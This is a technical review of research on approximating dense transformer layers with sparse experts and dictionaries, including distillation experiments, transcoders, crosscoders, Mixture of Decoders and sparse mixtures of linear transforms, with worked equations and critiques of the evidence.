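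Dense layers are not linear, and Boix-Adsera extends the result to some non-linear functions, namely polynomials in which each dictionary vector interacts with the rest of the input in a simple way. Suppose that the dictionary vectors are perpendicular and the layer computes

f(x) = Σᵢ (vᵢ · x)(aᵢ · x) wᵢ

with one term for each of the m dictionary vectors. Two neurons that square their readings can multiply two numbers s and t, because st = ((s + t)² − (s − t)²)/4. A dense layer can therefore compute f with 2m neurons. When x contains only k dictionary vectors, all the other terms are zero, and a mixture with one two-neuron expert per term runs 2k neurons. The general theorem replaces the single product by an interaction of rank r, meaning roughly a sum of r such products, and the width of each expert then grows in proportion to r. It still assumes an activation function that raises its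 input to a fixed power, which GELU and SwiGLU do not.

### The distillation test

To test the hypothesis on real models, Boix-Adsera used distillation, which trains a "student" network to copy the outputs of an existing one. The targets were the middle dense layers of three small language models, Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M. Boix-Adsera ran Wikipedia text through each model and recorded the vectors that reached the target layer, about 4 million for training and 200,000 for testing.

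Each expert student had 10,000 or 100,000 one-neuron experts, of which k ran on each input, plus a shared dense part of k neurons that always ran, for a total of 2k active neurons. For comparison, Boix-Adsera also trained dense students of various sizes, and scored every student by the share of the variance in the layer's output that it left unexplained.

On the real activations, the expert students had lower errors than dense students with the same number of active neurons. In Pythia-410M and Gemma-3-270M, some expert students matched dense students with eight times as many active neurons.

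Boix-Adsera then trained new students to copy the same layers on Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The expert students no longer had any clear advantage. The Gaussian vectors preserve the variance in each direction and the correlations between pairs of entries, but they lose any tendency for each vector to combine only a few directions. The experts' advantage must therefore depend on this kind of structure.

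The first theorem supports the same conclusion but may not apply to students of this size. Pythia-70M has d = 512. If a student runs 128 of 10,000 experts, mᵏ is 10⁵¹², or about e¹¹⁷⁹, which meets the theorem's condition only if c is at least 2.3, and the proof does not give a value for c. The theorem may also not apply because the students had a shared part and did not have to weight their experts equally. The Gaussian result is therefore useful as separate evidence.

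Two smaller comparisons suggest that a sparse approximation of a dense layer improves when part of it runs on every input. With 256 active neurons in Pythia-70M, a student made only of routed experts left 2.97% of the variance unexplained, while one that devoted half of those neurons to the shared part left 2.28%. A fully routed mixture can represent everything that the half-shared one can, so Boix-Adsera attributes the difference to easier training. Even so, the best student found runs half of its active neurons on every input, much like the converted models with shared experts. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) likewise reports that adding an always-on linear part to a sparse imitation of a dense layer improves the fit.

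The other comparison concerns the router, whose matrix Boix-Adsera built as a product of two thinner ones. Such a product can express only some of the routers that a full matrix can, yet it generally lowered the error substantially on real activations. Training evidently does not find the best student of a given design, so the reported errors are upper limits on what expert layers of this size could achieve.

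The "eight times fewer" figure applies only to the experts, because every input passes through the whole router. For Pythia-70M, the router's two thin matrices have an inner width of 128, so a router for 10,000 experts has about 1.3 million weights and one for 100,000 experts has about 12.9 million, compared with 2.1 million in the entire original layer. The largest students therefore do more computation than the layer they imitate. The extra weights alone do not explain the result, because the same routers gave no improvement on Gaussian data. But a large part of the layer's computation may have moved into the selection of experts, which a list of active experts does not explain.

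### Whether the layer or its inputs are sparse

The second theorem holds for every matrix A, including one filled with random numbers. In the standard-basis example, replacing the identity with a random matrix changes only the experts' outputs, so expert 2 now outputs the second column of that matrix. One expert per input still reproduces the layer perfectly, even though the layer is untrained, because all of the sparsity comes from the inputs.

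Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the related worry that methods that decompose a network's activations in isolation may find "features of the activations", which capture statistical patterns in the vectors, and miss the features that the model's computations use. Distillation is less exposed to this problem because the student must also match the layer's outputs. But the experts in the theorem's proof are features of the activations in this sense, each paired with whatever the layer does to it.

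The Gaussian control changes the inputs but keeps the trained layer. It shows that the inputs' structure is necessary for the experts' advantage, but at least two explanations fit this result. Almost any layer might be easy to copy on inputs with this structure. Or training may have made this layer's neurons respond selectively to the vectors it normally receives, so that few of them matter at a time. Gaussian inputs would probably disrupt that selectivity. The T5 models give some support to the second explanation, because their neurons became sparse only through training. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026) also cites experimental work that attributes this kind of sparsity solely to the dynamics of training.

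Testing an untrained layer on the same real activations would help show how much of the experts' advantage comes from training, but Boix-Adsera did not run this test. One would redraw the layer's weights at random, keeping their overall scale, and distil the result into expert and dense students as before. The test would compare the gap between the two kinds of student for the random and trained layers, since a random layer may be easier or harder for both students to approximate. If the experts kept their eightfold advantage, the original result would be little evidence of what the layer had learned. If the advantage largely vanished, training would account for most of it.

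At least some advantage seems likely in the untrained case. GELU is nearly linear for readings close to zero, so a layer with small random weights is close to the linear maps that the theorem covers. Random controls have also weakened other evidence for sparse structure. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones on several common measures.

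The closest published experiments give mixed evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, note that multiplying by any matrix preserves sparse structure. If x = Mz plus noise, where z has few large entries, then Wx = (WM)z plus noise, which has the same form with a different dictionary. They also passed artificial sparse vectors through an untrained two-layer network and measured how well a sparse dictionary could rebuild the outputs. The dictionary did only slightly better than with dense Gaussian inputs, because the network's outputs looked fairly sparse in both cases. This experiment is not the missing control, because the dictionary is given the outputs it rebuilds, whereas Boix-Adsera's students have to predict outputs from inputs.

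*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that training makes the connections between a dense layer's input and output features sparser. Farnik and colleagues trained one sparse dictionary on the layer's inputs and another on its outputs, with 32 features active in each, and measured how strongly each active input feature affects each active output feature. This gives 1,024 possible connections per token. Far fewer of these connections were strong in trained Pythia models than in copies with random weights, and the difference was largest when the dictionaries were trained to make connections sparse. But the whole transformer was randomised, so the layer's inputs changed along with the layer itself. The result therefore shows that training makes the combination of inputs and layer sparser, but not how much the layer contributes.

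They also found that the second theorem may describe real layers better than its restriction to linear maps suggests. When they varied one input feature and held the others fixed, an output feature responded linearly in 88% of 10,000 sampled cases. Part of this linearity comes from their method, which makes the relationships more linear than ordinary dictionaries do. Changing one feature at a time also cannot show how features interact.

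Even if the inputs account for all of the experts' advantage, the model could still have learned the structure, because the inputs to a middle layer depend on the earlier layers as well as the text. An untrained-layer control would show whether the target layer adds sparsity of its own, but not whether the sparsity in its inputs comes from the earlier layers or the text.

### A new layer, tested on its own

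Boix-Adsera does not build the student from the original weights, and presents this as an advantage because it allows much larger students than splitting up those weights would. The student's experts are therefore not parts of the original layer. For Pythia-70M, the largest student has about 49 times as many experts as the layer has neurons. Boix-Adsera nonetheless describes the work as effectively finding subcircuits within dense layers, which goes further than the experiment supports. Evidence from a closely related kind of model also gives reason for caution. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report that in sparse imitations of dense layers, units that do not match an original neuron vary more between training runs than units that do.

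A student that explains 97.7% of a layer's variance may still miss something that the rest of the model depends on, and Boix-Adsera does not report how the students affect the model's predictions. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the output. This method left much more variance unexplained than sparse imitations did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Some of what an imitation learns to reduce its squared error evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

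Each of Boix-Adsera's students also replaces a single layer, whereas the hypothesis covers all the dense layers of a model. Small errors could build up as each layer receives slightly wrong outputs from the one before. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) provides some evidence that this effect can be small in image recognition. It reports replacing all 12 dense layers of a model called CLIP with sparse imitations that explained 92.2% of the variance on average. Accuracy on a set of icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%, although the model's top answer changed for about one image in ten. Labeling icons is less sensitive to small errors than predicting text, where each error can affect every later word.

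## Sparse dictionaries: transcoders and crosscoders

Boix-Adsera's student models used a separate router to choose among their one-neuron experts. In a sparse dictionary, each unit, called a feature, does its own routing. The input's projection onto the feature's direction determines whether the feature is active and how strongly. The main kinds of dictionary have similar equations but predict different things, and only some describe what a dense layer does.

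### Autoencoders describe activations, not layers

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x from one point in a network and rebuilds it from a few dictionary vectors. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry zᵢ is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is the direction that feature i reads, and column i of W_dec is the direction it writes. There are usually far more features than entries in x. Training minimises

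‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The second term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Training uses this penalty instead of the number of active features because that number changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. Dunefsky and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the vector for "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" might split into features for personal pronouns, indirect objects and playing sports.

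An autoencoder's loss does not measure how well it captures a layer's computation. Suppose a dense layer contains the neuron c = ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b each represent a concept and equal 1 when it is present and 0 when it is not. The neuron outputs 1 only when both concepts are present. An autoencoder trained on the layer's inputs could find a and b, and one trained on its outputs could find c, but neither would contain the rule for computing c from a and b.

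One could try to recover the rule by removing a and watching c. If b = 1, c falls from 1 to 0, but if b = 0, c doesn't change. In a real layer, an early feature affects a later one through many neurons, and each neuron's slope depends on the whole input, so a measurement holds for only one input. For example, a test might show that a feature for Polish surnames triggers some later feature. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether English surnames would also trigger it, and whether Polish surnames always do.

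### Transcoders imitate the layer

A transcoder reads a dense layer's input and predicts its output. Writing rᵢ for the direction that feature i reads and wᵢ for the direction it writes, it computes

TC(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) wᵢ + b, where zᵢ(x) = ReLU(rᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and its training loss is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

where MLP(x) is the output of the original layer. The gate of expert i is zᵢ(x), and the expert itself is the fixed vector wᵢ, so all the computation happens in the gates. A ReLU dense layer has the same formula, which means that a transcoder is itself a dense layer, only wider and with sparser activations than the one it imitates. In the example above, a single feature could read a + b − 1 and write along c's direction, and its weights would then show the rule.

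Fixed experts also limit what a transcoder can do. As long as the same 32 features stay active, its output can vary along at most 32 directions, whereas the output of the original layer can vary along many more. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* introduced the skip transcoder to get around this. It adds a matrix that acts on every input:

TC_skip(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) wᵢ + b + W_skip x

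The matrix captures what the layer does linearly, as the shared part does in Boix-Adsera's best student models, and the features capture the rest.

### Splitting an effect into an activation and a weight

Transcoders make it possible to separate what depends on the input from what does not. Take feature j in an earlier layer and feature i in a later one. The later feature reads rᵢ · x′, where x′ is the residual stream when it reaches the later layer. That stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so the earlier layer contributes rᵢ · MLP(x) to the reading. If the transcoder matches the earlier layer well, its output can stand in for the layer's. Leaving out the constant term, this gives

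rᵢ · MLP(x) ≈ rᵢ · Σⱼ zⱼ(x) wⱼ = Σⱼ zⱼ(x) (wⱼ · rᵢ)

Feature j therefore contributes its activation zⱼ(x) times wⱼ · rᵢ. The dot product, called a virtual weight, is fixed after training, so only the activation depends on the input. If wⱼ = (1, 2) and rᵢ = (3, −1), the virtual weight is 1, so an activation of 4 adds 4 to the later reading and an activation of 0.5 adds 0.5.

The later feature's activation still depends partly on context, because the formula describes its reading before the ReLU. In the example with a and b, each concept adds 1 to a reading that starts at −1. Both weights are constant, but removing a changes the activation only when b is present. Virtual weights show which features can raise or lower a later feature's reading, but not whether a given change is enough to activate it.

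The formula also covers only the direct route at a single position in the text. Effects that travel between positions depend on how strongly attention connects them. The model also rescales the stream before each layer reads it, by a number that depends on the input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore describes its direct effects as exact only for given attention patterns and rescaling factors. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to an image generator and freezes these quantities at their values for one input, so its virtual weights can differ between inputs.

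Weights alone can still reveal a good deal about a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues calculated how much each token in GPT-2's vocabulary directly raises the activation of one early feature. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are surname endings, mostly Polish.

They also tried to work out what some features respond to without looking at the text that activates them. For a feature in the ninth layer, they combined weights with activations on hidden text and traced its inputs to earlier features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and confirmed this when they looked at the text. The test shows that the method can explain a transcoder's features, but the explanation applies to the original layer only to the extent that the transcoder matches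 it.

### How close the match is

Transcoders are mainly compared with autoencoders that reconstruct the same layer's output. The autoencoder's task is easier because its input is the vector it has to produce. Even so, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well or better with the same number of active features, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They chose the learning rate using only transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. Mazur and colleagues used the same architecture and training set-up for both and found that transcoders were comparable or slightly better.

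The table shows figures from *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* for the percentage increase in language models' prediction loss when a dictionary replaces the output of a dense layer.

| Model | Active features | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
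| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did best in every row. Plain transcoders did worse than autoencoders, contrary to the other two comparisons. They also got worse when they had twice as many active features, which should not happen with well-trained dictionaries, so some of these differences probably reflect how well the dictionaries were trained.

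The number of active features also makes skip transcoders look sparser than they are. The vectors in Pythia-160M have 768 entries, so W_skip has about 590,000 weights, all used on every input. The reading and writing directions of 32 active features have about 49,000 weights in total. Most of the active parameters are therefore in W_skip, which is dense and isn't included in the count of active features.

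McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, which includes transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They trained versions with about 16,000 and 256,000 features per layer, aiming for 10 or 100 active at a time, each with and without a skip matrix. The skip matrix again reduced the error for the same number of active features. They also fine-tuned some dictionaries to preserve the model's predictions as well as the layer's output, which addresses the mismatch between fit and predictions that Shabalin and Piotrowski found.

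Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder's features with the original layer's neurons on a single task. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 tends to continue with a number above 37, and its eleventh dense layer is important for this. They kept only the k transcoder features, or the k neurons, whose activations varied most across such prompts. For k below 24, the features preserved more of the ability than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which raised the probability of all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. A handful of features recovered most of the ability, but even the full transcoder did not match the original layer.

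### Crosscoders show where a feature persists

A network often keeps a feature in its residual stream for many layers, so separate dictionaries for each layer list it repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and the network combines them into feature 3, which is present at the last three. Separate autoencoders would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, most of them linked only because the same feature persists from one layer to the next.

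Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, which would ideally find just three. With aˡ for the activations at layer l, each feature has one activation but a separate reading and writing direction for every layer:

zᵢ = ReLU(Σₗ rᵢˡ · aˡ + bᵢ)

âˡ = Σᵢ zᵢ wᵢˡ + bˡ

The loss adds up over layers:

Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σₗ ‖wᵢˡ‖

The length ‖wᵢˡ‖ indicates how strongly feature i is present at layer l. In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, which suggests that neighbouring layers contain a lot of redundant structure. However, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss.

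A crosscoder can track a feature across layers without showing which features cause others. It groups activity that occurs on the same inputs into one feature. Suppose layer 5 writes a concept along direction u, and layer 6 detects u and writes along a new direction v. The crosscoder can represent this as one feature that points along u and then v, which hides the computation in layer 6. Something like this may be common, because Lindsey and colleagues found that most features' directions changed substantially between layers even while the features stayed strong. The basic crosscoder also reads all layers together, so its description of an early layer can depend on later layers, and its features can't simply be interpreted as causes.

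A crosscoder reveals more about computation when its inputs are restricted. In one variant, features read only the residual stream before a dense layer but must reconstruct both that stream and the layer's output. The features fell into three clear groups: some found only before the layer, some found on both sides, and some newly computed by the layer. One new feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues say they often saw this move from specific to general, but they did not measure how often.

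### Replacing all the dense layers together

The cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the output of the dense layer there and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write its prediction for layer l as

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} zᵏ

where zᵏ holds the activations of the features that read layer k. In expert terms, each gate controls several fixed vectors, one for each layer it writes to. The loss adds up the squared errors over all layers, plus a penalty of

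λ Σ tanh(c · ‖wᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

over all features, where wᵢ joins all of feature i's writing directions into one long vector and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one. That makes the penalty closer to a count than L1 is.

To imitate 17 dense layers, this design needs 17 · 18/2 = 153 writing matrices, while separate transcoders need 17. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer versions only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. But cross-layer features can affect distant layers directly, which shortens the chains of features that researchers have to follow. Lindsey and colleagues had warned that such a causal account probably differs from the model's actual mechanism.

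Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the dense layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, which had on the order of 100 active features at each position. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original gets right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy predictions and mistakes, so the match rate on ordinary text could be different. Cross-layer transcoders matched the original more often than separate transcoders for each layer did.

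Replacing a single layer typically raises the prediction loss by about 1%, so a 50% match is a large drop in comparison. One reason is that errors build up across layers. The features were learned from the original model's activations, but they now receive activations that errors in earlier layers have already changed.

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term for the part of each layer's output that the transcoders fail to reproduce. These terms make the outputs match the original model's exactly, but the method does not explain where the terms come from. Ameisen and colleagues note that the corrected model may still use different mechanisms from the original.

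### Feature splitting and absorption

Even a dictionary with no error could have misleading units. A broad feature in a small dictionary tends to split into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas, full stops and semicolons. The number of experts a layer appears to have, and what they respond to, therefore depend on the dictionary width the researcher chose.

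Absorption is harder to notice. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* describes a dictionary with a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the specific feature can replace the general one there. For example, if the general feature writes (1, 0) and the specific one writes (0, 1), together they produce the right output for "lion", (1, 1). If the specific feature writes (1, 1) instead, it produces that output alone and the general feature can stay inactive.

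- With both features at activation 1, the active count is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2λ.
- If the specific feature instead writes (1, 1)/√2, it can produce the same output alone with activation √2. The active count is 1 and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

Training therefore favours the second solution, in which the general feature means "starts with L, except in lion". This makes an inactive expert weak evidence that its concept is absent. For example, removing the general feature to test whether the layer uses the first letter of "lion" would have no effect, which could lead to the wrong conclusion that the letter plays no part.

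The evidence on how common feature absorption is in transcoders is mixed. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* found about as much absorption in transcoders as in autoencoders, though the measurements were noisy. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that their transcoders show neither splitting nor absorption by default, but that certain changes to training can cause both. The two papers studied different models and trained their dictionaries differently, so absorption may depend on the training method. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many late-layer transcoder features closely match single neurons, which could make those features less able to split or merge.

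One proposed remedy for feature splitting is the Matryoshka dictionary, which is trained so that its first few features give a usable reconstruction without the rest. This is meant to preserve broad features. McDougall and colleagues trained their autoencoders this way, but they list whether it resolves splitting as an open question.

### Features that only seem to belong to one model

Crosscoders can also compare two models. Researchers train one dictionary on the activations of a base model and its chat-trained version, with a separate writing direction for each model. If a feature's writing direction for the base model has zero length, the chat model appears to have learned that feature in chat training. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet and found between four and five thousand features specific to each, most of which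 they could not readily interpret.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can create such features. For feature j, the penalty is proportional to

zⱼ (‖wⱼ^base‖ + ‖wⱼ^chat‖)

and this can go wrong in two ways.

**Complete Shrinkage** can make a concept that both models share look like a chat-only feature. Suppose a concept has strength s in one model, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength t. The loss is (s − t)² + λt, which is lowest at t = s − λ/2, or at t = 0 if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 2 in the chat model is reconstructed at 1.5, while the same concept at strength 0.4 in the base model is reconstructed at zero.

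In **Latent Decoupling**, a crosscoder represents a concept shared by both models with separate base-only and chat-only features. The L1 penalty does not discourage this. If both models represent the concept with strength 1, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ for one shared feature and λ + λ = 2λ for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together.

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations:

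β^base = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β zⱼ(x) wⱼ^chat − h^base(x)‖²

where h^base(x) is the base model's activation vector. They calculate β^chat in the same way and take the ratio β^base/β^chat. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the test separately to what the crosscoder reconstructs and to what it misses shows which of the two problems is present. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the part it misses, and decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction.

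In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the L1 penalty labeled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. BatchTopK, the proposed fix, drops the penalty. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks the activations weighted by the lengths of the writing directions, keeps the top nk, and sets the rest to zero, so an average of k features per input stay active. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the length of a weak direction to zero. A shared feature also counts only once toward the nk limit, while a separated pair counts twice. With the same average of 100 active features per input, the BatchTopK crosscoder labeled fewer features as chat-only, but most of them passed the test.

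Minder and colleagues then added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They took the 3,176 features in each crosscoder that looked most chat-specific by the length of their directions, and split them into a top and a bottom half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

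The fix improves the labels much more than the reconstruction. With all their features added, the two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, 78% over those first nine tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they reconstructed. Neither crosscoder shows whether chat training created a feature or only changed when an existing one is active.

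The same problem could affect crosscoders that compare layers, although Minder and colleagues did not test this. The L1 penalty in these crosscoders applies to each layer's writing direction separately, so a feature that is weak in a layer may look absent from it. A feature could therefore seem to begin at a later layer than the one where the network first computes it.

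## Experts that are linear maps

Because each transcoder feature writes along one fixed vector, K active features can vary the output along at most K directions. The same limit applies to how a transcoder responds when its input changes slightly. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix of these responses: its entry in row a and column b is the rate at which output entry a changes as input entry b changes. Only the active features respond, so

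J = Σ wᵢ rᵢᵀ, summed over the active features

The matrix wᵢ rᵢᵀ turns any change in x into a multiple of wᵢ. The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its outputs span, so each term has rank 1 and the sum has rank at most K. If a transcoder for GPT-2 has 32 active features, changing x in a direction perpendicular to all 32 reading directions does not change the output, unless it switches a feature on or off. The dense layer's Jacobian is a similar sum over all 3,072 neurons and can have the full rank of 768.

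Two designs from 2025 avoid this limit by making each expert a linear map, so that an open gate applies a whole matrix.

### Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues replace a dense layer with

MxD(x) = Σₙ aₙ(x) Wₙ z, where z = φ(E x)

A dense layer turns its hidden vector into an output with one matrix, the decoder. A Mixture of Decoders (MxD) has tens of thousands of decoders and combines K of them on each input. A router computes a gate aₙ for each decoder, keeps the K highest gates and sets the rest to zero. The MxD's hidden vector z has as many entries as the original layer has neurons, and nothing forces any of them to zero.

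Storing that many decoders separately is impractical. For one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 86,000 of them would need 2.16 trillion weights, hundreds of times more than the whole model. Oldfield and colleagues instead build every decoder from one shared matrix D and a vector cₙ:

Wₙ = diag(cₙ) D

Here diag(cₙ) is the diagonal matrix with entries cₙ, so it multiplies each coordinate of the output by the matching entry of cₙ. The replacement layer now needs only 604 million weights. If cₙ contains no zeros, the scaling is invertible, so Wₙ has the same rank as D. In the trained models, the experts averaged 99% of the maximum possible rank.

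The factorisation also shortens the calculation. If C is the matrix whose columns are the vectors cₙ, then

MxD(x) = Σₙ aₙ (cₙ ⊙ D z) = (C a) ⊙ (D z)

where ⊙ again multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (Oldfield and colleagues transpose their matrices, so they write Wₙ = D diag(cₙ) and (Cᵀa) * (Dᵀz).) For example, let D z = (2, 3), c₁ = (1, 2) and c₂ = (0.5, −1), with gates of 1 and 2. The experts output (2, 6) and (1, −3), and the weighted sum is (4, 0). The short formula first combines the scaling vectors into (2, 0), then multiplies by (2, 3) to get the same result.

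### How much belongs to each expert

The short formula shows that each expert only rescales the coordinates of a dense output that all experts share. In the example, both experts start from (2, 3). Apart from its gate, an MxD expert consists of the vector cₙ, which has as many entries as the writing direction of a transcoder feature. Its high rank comes from E and D, which run in full on every input, rather than from a rich computation of its own.

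The N experts are linearly dependent. In GPT-2, each cₙ has 768 entries, so at most 768 of the 21,490 decoders are linearly independent, and the others are weighted sums of those.

Rescaling coordinates is also an imprecise way to change concepts, because a concept's direction usually mixes many coordinates. Suppose two concepts point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). An expert that doubles the first coordinate turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), which equals 1.5 · (1, 1) + 0.5 · (1, −1). This strengthens the first concept but also introduces some of the second.

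A more serious problem is that the original layer is a special case of this design. If we copy E and D from the original layer, set every entry of one cₙ to 1 and hold that expert's gate at 1, the replacement matches the dense layer exactly with K = 1. So a close fit with few active experts is not by itself evidence that the layer divides into experts.

### Testing the Mixture of Decoders

Oldfield and colleagues compared MxDs with transcoders and skip transcoders of about the same total size in GPT-2, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B. They trained 108 sparse layers and measured how much each raised the model's prediction loss when it replaced a dense layer. MxDs had the lowest loss at every active count. At the smallest counts, their squared error was up to ten times lower than the transcoders'.

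They also gave the models the first four words of 512 texts and compared the next 32 tokens with the original model's. MxDs reproduced the original continuation far more often. When Pythia-410M continued a sentence about a Romanian newspaper, for example, both the original and the MxD version cited a report from the "Ministry of Interior and Security", but the transcoder version cited the "Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade".

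An MxD and a transcoder with the same number of active units still require very different amounts of computation. In Llama 3.2 3B, both designs score all their units on every input, which takes 264 million weights in the MxD and 302 million in the transcoder. A transcoder with 32 active features then uses about 98,000 weights to write its output. An MxD with 32 active experts uses the same number for its scaling vectors, plus 75 million in its shared dense part, which is as many as the entire original layer has.

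Several results suggest that this dense part accounts for much of the accuracy. MxDs preserved the model's performance about equally well regardless of how many experts were active, as one would expect if the experts made only modest corrections. Accuracy also depended heavily on the form of the hidden vector. In the models that use GELU, replacing it with ReLU raised the error, in some cases doubling it. In Llama, whose dense layers are gated, an MxD with an ordinary hidden layer had almost ten times the error of one with a gated hidden layer.

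Another experiment compared MxDs with an earlier design, μMoE, whose experts have limited rank. In the notation above, a μMoE layer computes

B ((C a) ⊙ (D z))

where B has R columns, and an MxD is the case in which B is the identity matrix. The prediction loss rose as R fell, and Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the most faithful approximations need experts of full rank. But all the experts share B, so a small R confines the output to the same R dimensions on every input. The experiment shows that the layer as a whole needs many output dimensions, which could be true even if each expert needed only a few. Even the low-rank versions did far better than transcoders, and they too had a dense hidden vector.

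Oldfield and colleagues varied the sparsity rule and the hidden layer in their ablations, but they did not report training the same layer with a single fixed decoder. That control would directly show how much the router and experts add.

To test whether the experts specialise, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a property of a text from one expert's gate score. On 24 tasks about whole texts, such as identifying the topic of a news article or the programming language of some code, the best single experts were competitive with the best transcoder features. The experts did slightly worse on average on ten tasks about people's surnames, such as predicting a person's occupation. These results concern only the gates, and a router can sort inputs into recognisable kinds even if the matching decoders do nothing recognisable.

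Steering also tests the decoders. Oldfield and colleagues added 100 times an expert's output to the layer's output and had the model continue the prompt "Let's talk about" ten times. Two language models then rated whether the continuations shared a theme and were fluent. For the first 100 experts, the scores were similar to those for transcoder features. Amplifying an expert this strongly can show that it pushes the text towards some theme, but not what it contributes at normal strength.

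The trained MxDs routed every token through one shared expert and used the other K − 1 for more specific patterns, although they weren't designed to do this. Converted models and Boix-Adsera's best students also have an always-on part, but researchers built it in. Randomly varying the number of active experts between 16 and 48 during training, instead of fixing it at 32, largely eliminated the shared expert in MxDs with little effect on the error. This makes sense because the experts still share E and D, so the layer has an always-on computation even without a shared expert.

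### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

In a preliminary report from July 2025, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe a design without a shared dense part. A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) computes

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) Uₜ Vₜ x

Each map has its own gate, which opens when the dot product of the input x with eₜ exceeds bₜ. The matrix Vₜ reduces x to r numbers, and Uₜ expands them to the length of the output, so the map has rank at most r. Low rank keeps the number of weights manageable without requiring the maps to share weights.

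*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a move from extracting features to extracting operations, and gives modular addition as an example. Suppose a model represents the hours of a clock as points on a circle, 30 degrees apart, with 0 at (1, 0) and 3 at (0, 1). Adding three hours is then a 90-degree rotation, which the map (u, v) → (−v, u) performs for every starting hour. Twelve such maps, each with a gate that detects the number to be added, cover all 144 sums. Transcoders tend instead to use lookup features, each of which stores the sum for a specific combination of numbers.

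Lindsey and colleagues used trial and error to divide the weights among maps. The best arrangement they found uses five ranks, halving from 512 to 32. Each time the rank halves, the number of maps doubles, so there are 16 maps of rank 32 for every map of rank 512. All five sets have the same total rank and about the same number of weights. For a given total number of weights, this mixture performed better than maps of uniform rank.

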